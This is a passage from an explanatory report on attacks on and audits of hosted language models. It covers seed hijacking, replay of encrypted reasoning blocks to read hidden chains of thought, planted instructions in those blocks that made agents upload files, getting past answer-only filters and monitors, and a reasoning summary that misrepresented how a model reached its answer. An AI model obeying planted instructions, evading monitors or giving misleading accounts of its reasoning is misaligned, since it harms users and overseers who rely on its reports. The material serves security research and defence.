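Recovering the seed has a clearer use against image generators, which turn random noise determined by the seed into a picture. An attacker who wants the prompt behind a picture can try different prompts and compare the results with the original, but this works poorly with the wrong seed, because changing the seed can alter the picture more than changing the wording does. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) recovered about 95% of the seeds behind images on the sharing site CivitAI, taking 140 minutes for each. With those seeds, their reconstructed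 prompts produced images closer to the originals than earlier methods did.

Some of the image tools seemed to use longer seeds, but PyTorch, the software library they run on, kept only the lowest 32 bits when it generated the noise on an ordinary processor. If a generator used all 64 bits, a search as fast as the 12-second one would take a single graphics processor about 1,600 years. But ten thousand processors would need two months, so 128 bits would be safer.

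A long seed isn't enough if weaknesses in the generator let an attacker avoid trying every seed. According to PyTorch (2020), neither of its standard generators is suitable for cryptography. These are Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and Philox on Nvidia's graphics processors. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) describes practical attacks on Philox and a similar generator, Threefry, that need little computation.

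### Replacing the random numbers

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) distinguishes existing weaknesses in a generator from deliberate tampering with the software. Seed searches exploit existing weaknesses. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is about tampering.

Their attack replaces the function that supplies the random number. Once the model has computed its probabilities, the altered function finds the interval for the token the attacker wants and returns the midpoint of that interval. To force the third token in the earlier example, it returns 0.9. The engine then picks that token in the normal way. The attacker doesn't need to know the seed, because the function ignores the real draw.

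On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the attack produced exactly the intended tokens in 538 of 540 trials. Both failures involved a token with a probability below one in ten million, whose interval was too narrow for 32-bit numbers to represent. The attack never failed in 720 trials on four newer models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Safety training made no difference because it changes the probabilities but not the step that picks a token.

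An ordinary caller can't do any of this. The attacker needs access to the memory of the server's process. A dishonest provider has that access, and an outsider could get it by slipping altered code into a package that the provider installs. Anyone with that access could also rewrite the answer directly, but changing the draws leaves the model's weights and probabilities normal, so checks of those find nothing.

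You et al. also argue that the attack evades monitors that measure how surprising the text is to the model. That seems doubtful when the attacker forces unlikely tokens. Ten tokens in a row with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each would occur by chance once in $10^{30}$ attempts, and anyone who scored the finished text with the same model would notice.

### A quantum source or a cryptographic generator?

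As a defence, You and colleagues took random numbers from a device that measures quantum fluctuations of light. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials with the ordinary generator and in none with the quantum device. The median time per token rose by 0.6%, but the 95th percentile rose by 59%.

They reject cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness, because an attacker who controls the software can replace that output. But the same attacker can replace the quantum numbers. In the test, the device produced 50 million values in advance and stored them in a file, which the engine read through ordinary software. Someone with access to the server could read the values before the engine used them, overwrite them, or alter the function that fetched them. The defence worked because the engine no longer used the compromised function,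 so an untouched cryptographic generator should have worked equally well.

You and colleagues reply that tampering with a separate device requires access to the hardware or its driver. This is true of the device, but the numbers still pass through the engine's software. They also recommend continuous statistical testing, which would catch a broken device but not an attacker who returned well-distributed numbers and changed only a few.

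A cryptographic generator with a long secret seed is enough to stop outsiders from predicting the draws, and it needs no special hardware. PyTorch released one in 2020 that runs on CPUs and GPUs, and Alich and colleagues found that their secure replacement had a negligible effect on AI workloads overall. Neither a cryptographic generator nor a hardware source of randomness protects against someone who controls the server, so the operator has to verify the software itself.

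### Working out the temperature and other settings

Repeated answers can also reveal a service's sampling settings. A company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model may spend money tuning them. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) estimates that having people compare nine configurations would cost $63,000.

To find the temperature $T$, the attacker needs the model's original probabilities for two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The attacker sends the same prompt many times and records how often each token comes next, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Since the engine divides every logit by $T$,

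$$T=\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(f_1/f_2)}.$$

If the original probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, and the two tokens come up 5,707 and 2,751 times in 10,000 replies, then $T$ is $\ln(0.5/0.3)/\ln(5{,}707/2{,}751)$ = 0.511/0.730, or 0.70. Chance variation makes this estimate uncertain by about 0.02. With 1,000 replies the uncertainty would be about 0.07, which fits the finding by Naseh and colleagues that 1,000 queries were too few and 10,000 were enough.

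Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, which the attacker can find by counting how many different tokens appear. This took 700 queries when the service kept 30 tokens and 8,000 when it kept 100. Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens, which makes the remaining ones more frequent. If a token with an original probability of 0.5 appears 62.5% of the time, the service must have kept tokens with a total probability of 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

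Naseh and colleagues correctly identified the decoding method in all 100 simulated services with random settings. The attack cost between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3. They chose the hidden settings themselves and didn't attack anyone's product. Their attacker could read the original probabilities from OpenAI's interface or compute them with an open model. OpenAI's interface no longer provides those probabilities for its most capable models.

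A newer method, from *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026), needs only one text. It computes the logits at every position and looks for the temperature at which the chosen tokens' logits add up to their expected total under the model. For most models, the estimate was close to the true temperature on 200-token texts they had generated themselves. The method also worked when some models were used to estimate the temperature of text from related models, but for other pairs the estimate was almost unrelated to the true temperature. It fails at very low temperatures because different temperatures produce the same text.

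The estimated temperature also depends on the subject of the text. With one Qwen model, the estimate averaged 0.92 for human-written Python code and 1.10 for jokes, and individual texts varied by 0.10 to 0.15 around those averages. A single short text is therefore weak evidence for a small difference in settings.

Many newer services leave an attacker less to discover, because they are built on another company's model and can't set their own temperature. A developer's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't let callers change the sampling settings, and in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* another developer reports that a small GPT-5 model accepted only a temperature of 1.

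## Why could encrypted reasoning returned by interfaces be read?

Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem in a long text called its chain of thought. Providers that withhold log-probabilities for these models also hide much of this text. Customers pay for its tokens but usually see only a summary. Several providers still send customers the full chain of thought as an encrypted block. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary customer could read these blocks without breaking the encryption.

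### Why providers hide reasoning and then send it out

The main commercial reason for keeping reasoning secret is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Reasoning lets the student model learn from every step the teacher took, rather than from the final answer alone. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the copying of reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to a DeepSeek campaign that targeted Claude's reasoning, among other things.

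Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a model that writes plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and the summary. A student model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test when trained on such reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, and 68.4% when trained on answers alone.

Secrecy also has a safety purpose. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning. Training on the reasoning could teach a model to disguise what it is doing, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

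The model often needs its earlier reasoning, for example when it receives the results of a search it requested. The provider could store the reasoning between requests. But the cryptographer Green (2026) explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that many services treat each request as independent, and some customers use modes in which the provider retains no data. In these cases, the customer's software keeps the whole conversation and sends it back with each request. Encryption lets the software send back the reasoning too, without being able to read or change it.

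### What the encryption leaves unchecked

The providers haven't published their designs, but the blocks behave like authenticated encryption. With a secret key $K$, a number $n$ used only once, the reasoning $r$ and some associated data $a$, the server computes

$$(c,t)=\mathrm{Enc}_K(n,\,r;\,a).$$

Here $c$ is the unreadable text and $t$ is a tag, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The tag also covers the associated data $a$, which isn't secret. When the block comes back, the server decrypts it only if the tag matches $n$, $c$ and $a$, so changing a single character of the encrypted text produces an error.

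This keeps the reasoning secret in transit and proves that the provider made the block. By itself, it doesn't restrict who can use the block, in which conversation or with which model. If $a$ contains none of those details, a block from Alice's conversation is also valid in Bob's. Bob never gets the key, but the server decrypts the block for him and passes the text to a model that can repeat it.

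Green found in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old encrypted reasoning blocks in new sessions and in other accounts, and inferred that each company probably used one encryption key for all users. In one trial, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number appeared in a conversation on another account that had received only the block. But the model mostly kept information private when he had told it to, even after he moved the block.

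Panfilov and colleagues got further by moving blocks between models. Providers train their strongest models more heavily than their cheaper ones not to reveal their reasoning. The researchers gave a block from Claude Opus 4.8 to the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could get to copy out the reasoning. The larger model's training made no difference because they asked that model only for an ordinary answer.

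They tested six models from each of three providers in July 2026:

| Provider | Which models could use another model's blocks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | All six, except that only Claude Fable 5 could use blocks from Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all six; the three older models could use only their own |
| Google | All six |

Panfilov and colleagues checked the recovered text by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. Across 120 programming problems per model, the median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the texts were within 5% of the reported length. Matching lengths don't prove that the words are the same, and the researchers had no original texts to compare.

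### Copying a model's reasoning

The paper describes four ways to abuse this fault, and distillation is the most obvious. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 blocks of 12,000 tokens each through Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. If the attacker takes the blocks from logs that other people have published, someone else has already paid for the expensive reasoning, and monitoring the stronger model for suspicious requests wouldn't help because the attacker doesn't send it any.

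The researchers also used the recovered texts to look for past distillation. They gave Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, the first 1% of Opus 4.8's reasoning on a question and let it continue freely. On 15 science and mathematics questions, this raised a measure of phrase overlap between Kimi K3's visible answer and Opus's from 0.160 to 0.305. For Inkling, another open model, the measure rose only from 0.205 to 0.217. The researchers consider these results suggestive, but not proof that anyone trained Kimi K3 on Claude's reasoning.

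### Private data in published logs

Developers often publish logs of their AI agents' work so that others can reproduce it. They can remove passwords from the visible text, but not from the encrypted reasoning blocks, which they can't read. Asking the agent to clean up the log can put more secrets in those blocks, because the model may list in its hidden reasoning every secret it has to remove.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent sessions from the public sites GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. A language model then searched the decoded text for sensitive data and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in. About 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the sessions contained sensitive data.

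Some of the sessions were benchmark runs in which the agent worked for an invented person with an invented passport and payment card. The credentials from real users' sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

By a broader count, genuine sessions yielded 704 sensitive items, but 640 of them already appeared in the visible conversation. The additional leak was therefore 64 items, which is smaller than the headline suggests. The overlap is good evidence that the decoding was accurate, since a model making things up would be very unlikely to invent the same key that appears in the log. The 64 hidden items can't be checked this way. Private logs probably contain more secrets than public ones, though an attacker would have to obtain them first.

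### Dangerous information behind a harmless answer

An attacker can also ask a question that makes the model reason about something dangerous but give a harmless answer. Filters that inspect only the answer don't block the response, and the attacker then decodes the reasoning. In the paper's example, Opus 4.8 advised car makers on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning discussed how thieves exploit particular makes. This one example shows that the attack was possible but doesn't establish how much dangerous information it would have yielded.

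### Instructions hidden inside a block

The fourth abuse is planting text for somebody else's model to read. The attacker gets a model to reason about a malicious instruction, puts the resulting block in a shared session and waits for someone to resume that session. The victim's model then treats the instruction as its own earlier thinking.

Panfilov and colleagues made a block containing an instruction to copy presentations to an outside server. They gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol along with an unrelated request for a script that adds a slide. The script added the slide and uploaded the file. In a longer test, they put a block near the end of a published research session by Opus 4.7. When they resumed the session, the model kept notes on its methods and uploaded them after every change.

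Neither the user nor a program that monitors the visible conversation could have found the instruction. But the upload command was in the finished script, so a user who read the code before running it could have noticed it. The attack also works only if the victim continues a stranger's session.

### Binding a block to its context

The server can prevent most of this by including the context in $a$. Suppose a block's tag covers Alice's account number, 17. If Bob sends the block from account 23, the server compares the two numbers and rejects it. Bob can't change the 17 to 23 without making the tag invalid. The server must take the 23 from Bob's login, not from the block, because a valid block proves only where it came from.

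Binding blocks to accounts protects people who publish their logs, and it also stops planted blocks. It does nothing against distillation, in which attackers decode blocks from their own accounts. For that, Panfilov and colleagues propose tying each block to its conversation and to the block before it. If $r_k$ is the reasoning in block $k$, the associated data of the next block would be

$$a_{k+1}=H\bigl(\text{user}\,\|\,\text{session}\,\|\,H(r_k\,\|\,s_2)\,\|\,s_1\bigr),$$

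where $H$ is a cryptographic hash, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are salts, and the double bars join pieces of text. A block taken alone into a new conversation would fail because both the session and the preceding block would be different.

Honest customers also go back and try a different question, drop old turns to save space, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation. A strict chain would break if someone removed a block from the middle, so the paper suggests requiring only that the remaining blocks stay in their original order. The provider would verify these blocks against a single hash that summarises the whole conversation (the root of a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left).

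| What the provider binds or changes | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Reading or planting blocks across accounts | Decoding one's own blocks | Nobody else can resume a shared session with its reasoning |
| Session and previous block | Moving a single block | Replaying a whole conversation in order | Editing and shortening become more complicated |
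| Model | Decoding through a weaker model | Persuading the original model | Switching models loses the earlier reasoning |
| Retiring old keys | Decoding blocks published before the fix | Copies already decoded | Old paused sessions lose their reasoning |

A provider could instead store the reasoning and send the customer only a random identifier. There would then be no encrypted block to move, but the provider would need more storage, and this wouldn't suit customers who don't want their data retained. The provider could also discard the reasoning after every turn, but the model would then have to work some things out again.

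### How the providers responded

Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing them. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might add a warning for application developers.

About five weeks after Green's post, somebody began extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and having the model write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the activity grew from a low level until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28,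 when it says it stopped the campaign.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence. It said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It also said the operators "did not break our encryption", which is accurate because the server decrypted the blocks for them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, and by August the attacks no longer worked on any of them. The researchers say the fixes include hashing session details into the encrypted block, so that it works only in its own conversation and with its own model, but they don't say which provider made which fix. OpenAI confirmed fixing the bug that allowed decryption in a different conversation. For Anthropic and Google, the evidence of a fix is that the researchers could no longer repeat their attacks.

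OpenAI's August fix didn't cover its encrypted summaries of long conversations, and these could still expose hidden reasoning until a further fix on October 23 (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

In November, OpenAI described further changes in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that the interface now ties reasoning to the messages before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that followed. Filters also check whether the model puts its reasoning into commands it sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held for real attackers, collecting 10,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 5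 million attempts, up from about 18,500.

### What better encryption can't hide

Some risk remains however well a provider binds its blocks, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden" and advise users to delete the blocks before sharing a log. Anyone who has already shared a log containing these blocks should treat any secrets in it as exposed and replace them.

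Encryption also doesn't hide how long the model reasoned. Green gave a model a secret number and told it not to reveal it, then had it do a long calculation if a chosen bit of the number was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answers were the same, but the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time distinguished the two cases. Users of an ordinary chatbot can measure the response time. He ran ten trials for each of eight bits. Tying blocks to a user or session wouldn't prevent this leak.

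Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to notice when a model goes wrong. O'Shei argues that people who run agents need to see the reasoning so they can stop a bad process early, and the summaries they get can mislead. When Opus 4.8 solved a competition geometry problem, the summary described a methodical derivation, but the recovered reasoning showed that the model had recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before trying to solve it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which would let far more people examine it once there is less left to copy.

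## How can a customer check what a remote service actually runs?

When a customer requests a model by name, neither the text nor the bill they receive proves which model produced the text. The provider chooses the weights, their precision, the sampling code and the hardware, and can change any of them without changing the name. Such a change may be a reasonable way to save money, a mistake or fraud, and the customer often can't tell which.

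### One name, different answers

Cloudflare has published unusually detailed figures on what it saves by using an 8-bit KV cache on its decode machines. With Kimi K2.6, the same machines hold about 1.37 million tokens of context, up from 686,000 with a 16-bit cache. They served 64 requests at once at 2,192 tokens a second, compared with at most 32 requests at 1,558 tokens a second with 16 bits. The cost per token fell by about 30%.

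Cloudflare calls the answers indistinguishable. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94.24% to 94.09%, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 92.2% to 92.6%. The largest drop was on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, from 80.29% to 79.29%. If Cloudflare ran all 12,032 questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, so one such gap among seven measures isn't surprising. None of the seven measures tests whether the model still resists attacks.

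In another economy, resistance to attack fell faster than usefulness. Ordinary speculative decoding leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, but some faster variants accept more of the proposed tokens than the strict rule allows. If the large model gives a token probability $p$ and the proposer gives it $q$, one variant accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{q}+\varepsilon\right).$$

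In the earlier example with "Paris" and "Lyon", setting $\varepsilon=0.3$ raises the chance of accepting a proposed "Lyon" from 25% to 55%, so the service outputs "Lyon" 22% of the time instead of 10%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six such variants on two pairs of models, each with a large model of 8 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the system did as well as the large model alone, and 0 means it did as badly as the proposer.

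| Test | Strict rule (Qwen3; Llama 3) | Loosened rules, average (Qwen3; Llama 3) | Speed-up on Qwen3, strict and loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.00; 0.98 | 0.93; 0.92 | 1.81; 1.82 |
| Programming | 0.95; 0.93 | 0.87; 0.81 | 1.65; 1.76 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1.02; 0.91 | 0.78; 0.68 | 1.05; 1.54 |
| Ignoring planted instructions | 0.92; 0.98 | 0.70; 0.76 | 1.06; 1.44 |

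The strict rule should score exactly 1, so gaps of up to about 0.09 may be noise. Programming performance also fell, but the losses under attack were at least about twice as large. On mathematics with Qwen3, the loosened rules added almost no speed. Most of the extra speed came on the attack prompts, which the small model would comply with and the large one would refuse.

The first few tokens largely determine whether an answer is a refusal, so a wrongly accepted token does the most harm there. Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter rule to the early tokens, which cut attack success by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speed-up. Common serving engines, including vLLM and SGLang, support loosened acceptance, and a customer who tested a service only on mathematics would hardly notice if the operator turned it on.

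Quality can also fall when nobody intends it. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that overlapped in August and early September of that year:

- **Routing.** Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing.
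- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
- **A compiler bug.** Two parts of the sampling code worked at different precisions and disagreed about which token was the most likely. The engine sometimes dropped the best token altogether.

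The faults affected different models on different hardware at different times, so users' reports seemed inconsistent. Anthropic's quality tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a customer who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again, so some customers could be affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

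Outright substitution is best documented among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models*, the 2026 audit that found a reseller serving GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, identified 17 such resellers used in 187 academic papers. It tested three of them closely, and 45.83% of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model. Because that figure covers only three grey-market sellers, it is little evidence of how often established providers substitute models, but it casts doubt on published research that relied on such sellers.

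### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The available checks differ in how much access and cooperation they need:

| Check | What the customer needs | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text | A trusted copy, or another service that offers the model | A different distribution of answers | Many requests |
| Tracking token probabilities | Log-probabilities from the interface | A change since an earlier date | Very small |
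| Re-running with a known seed | A trusted copy, and a provider that follows the seed | A wrong model, precision or sampling method in particular answers | One pass through the copy per answer |
| Secure hardware | A provider that uses it, and published software | Software other than the approved version | A modest slowdown |
| Cryptographic proof | A provider that produces proofs | Any departure from the agreed calculation | Minutes of computing per token |

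The customer can compare samples of the service's text with samples from a trusted reference, which is the method that requires the least cooperation from the provider. If the model is open, the customer can run a trusted copy as the reference. If it is closed, the customer can check a reseller against the developer's own interface, but nobody outside the company has a reference for checking the developer itself.

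Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and the reference, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. They measure the distance between the sets with

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the reference, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose every answer is one word, and the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and the service 70%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The result is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08, whereas two identical models would give 0. To see whether chance could explain a measured distance, the auditor shuffles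 the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets are as far apart.

The test detected a range of alterations at a median rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models. At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for one or two of these. The test doesn't show whether the other flagged endpoints used lower precision, had a fault or served another model.

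A provider could recognise this kind of audit, because few ordinary customers send the same prompt ten times. It could then give the auditor the real model and everyone else a cheaper one. Or it could substitute the cheaper model in only a fraction $f$ of requests. The distance shrinks in proportion to $f$, so the number of answers the auditor needs grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{f^2}.$$

If the provider cheats on one request in ten, the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers. The same arithmetic applies to honest faults. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests at random, like Anthropic's routing error at the start, would take more than 15,000 times as many answers to detect as the same fault affecting all of them. (Sticky routing would make detection easier for an unlucky customer and nearly impossible for a lucky one.)

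*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later method that is harder for the provider to recognise. The auditor sends each prompt to the service only once and ranks the answer among several answers from the reference copy. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, but if they differ, some ranks come up more often than others. The prompts can look like ordinary traffic, though the auditor still needs many of them.

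### Tracking token probabilities

If a service returns log-probabilities, an auditor can watch them for small shifts. Checking that two values are equal isn't enough, because even the genuine model's values vary slightly with batch-dependent rounding.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output many times and test whether the average log-probabilities have changed since the last measurement. The test detected model changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

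Comparing a service's log-probabilities over time reveals only changes, so it would miss a service that has run a cheaper model than advertised from the start. It might also flag a legitimate move to new hardware, and it doesn't work on models whose interfaces no longer return log-probabilities.

### Re-running an answer with its seed

The checks described so far use many answers to judge a service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tests individual answers. Its purpose is to detect a hacked server that smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in its choice of words, but it also exposes a substituted model or a software fault.

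The provider and the verifier agree on a seed. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. Because it already has the whole text, it can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at 3 to 10 times that of decode, so checking 1% of all answers would add 0.1% to 0.3% to computing costs.

vLLM's sampling method, with its separate random number for each candidate token, amounts to adding noise to each log-probability and picking the highest total. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2:

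| Token | Log-probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| Second | −1.20 | 0.90 | **−0.30** |
| Third | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.41 |

An honest provider returns the second token. If the service returned the first instead, that token's total would be 0.29 too low, which rounding errors of around 0.01 couldn't explain. If the two totals differed by only 0.002, rounding could easily have reversed their order. The verifier therefore measures how far each returned token's total falls below the highest total, rather than requiring an exact match. This tolerance also lets a dishonest provider pass if its alteration changes the totals no more than ordinary rounding does.

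Four-bit quantisation falls outside that margin. Rinberg and colleagues cite parallel work in which the check identified 4-bit models from at most 300 tokens of output. It ranked a quantised sample as more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their own detector cut the data that a hacked server could hide to less than 0.5%, which would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, giving under 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. Over a million checks, the first rate would mean as many as 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100.

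Other methods ask the provider to send a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each answer, and compare it with a fingerprint from the trusted copy. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a provider could cheat by writing the answer with a cheaper model, running it once through the real one, and sending the real model's fingerprint. That takes much less compute than generating the answer with the real model. A shared seed prevents this, because the cheaper model's tokens usually aren't the ones the real model would have picked with the same random numbers.

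If every request has a seed, the customer can check ordinary answers later, and the provider can't tell in advance which ones will be checked. If each check were perfect, 50 random checks would have a 99.5% chance of catching a provider that cheats on one answer in ten.

The provider has to cooperate by following the seed exactly, which OpenAI, for one, doesn't promise to do. The verifier also needs the weights. Few customers could afford to run a reference copy of the largest open models, and a customer of a closed model would have to rely on an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights.

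### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Secure hardware lets a customer check the software before sending a prompt. A processor with a sealed region computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The customer's program checks the signature, compares the hash with the published one, and encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed region can read it. If the signed record also covers the weights, the provider can't swap the model without changing the hash. A developer can publish the hash of a closed model without revealing the weights, though customers must still trust that the hash belongs to the model they read about.

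In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for large models with long prompts. Forging a signature should be practically impossible as long as the signing keys stay secret. But in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extracted such keys from current server processors by tapping the connection to the memory chips with equipment costing under $1,000. This attack requires physical access to the machine, which the provider has.

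A valid hash also doesn't show that the approved software works correctly. Software with Anthropic's compiler bug would have passed the hash check, and so would software with the SGLang bug that put other customers' data into answers at Cloudflare.

A customer can check a cryptographic proof of what the provider ran without trusting the provider's hardware. The provider publishes a short commitment to the weights, a number that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the output follows from those weights and the customer's prompt. The customer doesn't need the weights to check the proof, and the chance of accepting a false one is negligible. Rinberg and colleagues put the proving time for models the size of Llama 2 at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 500 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take about 28 hours, so for now such proofs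 are practical only for rare spot checks or much smaller models.

### Tokens that only the provider can count

A customer can count the tokens in visible text with the model's published tokeniser, but not those in hidden reasoning. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens and the provider bills for 2,400, the customer sees nothing odd, because the length of the reasoning varies between runs.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit by a trusted third party. The provider computes a fingerprint of every hidden token, combines the fingerprints in a hash tree, and commits to the top of the tree. The auditor requests fingerprints from random places in the tree to check that it holds as many tokens as the bill states. A second check compares the meaning of the hidden text with the question and the answer, to detect filler added to the reasoning. *CoIn* detected inflated counts up to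 94.7% of the time, but it requires the provider to build the trees.

Without the provider's help, a customer can make only rough checks. If a model normally writes 50 tokens a second, a bill for 10,000 hidden tokens after a 20-second wait is implausible. If the interface returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted block, the size of the block should also grow with the number of tokens billed, although a dishonest provider could pad it.

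Panfilov and colleagues recovered encrypted reasoning through a fault that exposed it, and the recovered texts were typically as long as the reported token counts. This is the best evidence so far, and it suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weren't routinely inflating those counts in July 2026. The fixes that protected the reasoning also removed this way of checking.

### Two million planted secrets

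A service can run the right model and still mishandle prompts, and comparing answers would not reveal it. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, reports testing for this by seeding two million prompts with canary tokens, secrets that exist nowhere else and raise an alarm when somebody uses them.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method in detail. Between July and November 2026, the team sent canary prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own web links and login details, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so any use of a key could be traced to one prompt, model, route and privacy setting. To trace the routes, the team included the address of an image on a Dragos server and recorded which machines fetched it. It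 also sent slightly broken requests so that each intermediary added its own error message. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred passed through a system that the team couldn't identify.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Moore's team sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred planted keys. Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the team thinks the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt but, as Moore points out,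 doesn't help when an attacker is already inside.

Other leaks involved no break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request, sellers switched on logging and read what came through. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. The team also found a gateway that forwarded some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers.

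An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory fetched the links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. This also happened when the prompts went through American companies that host the laboratory's models. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

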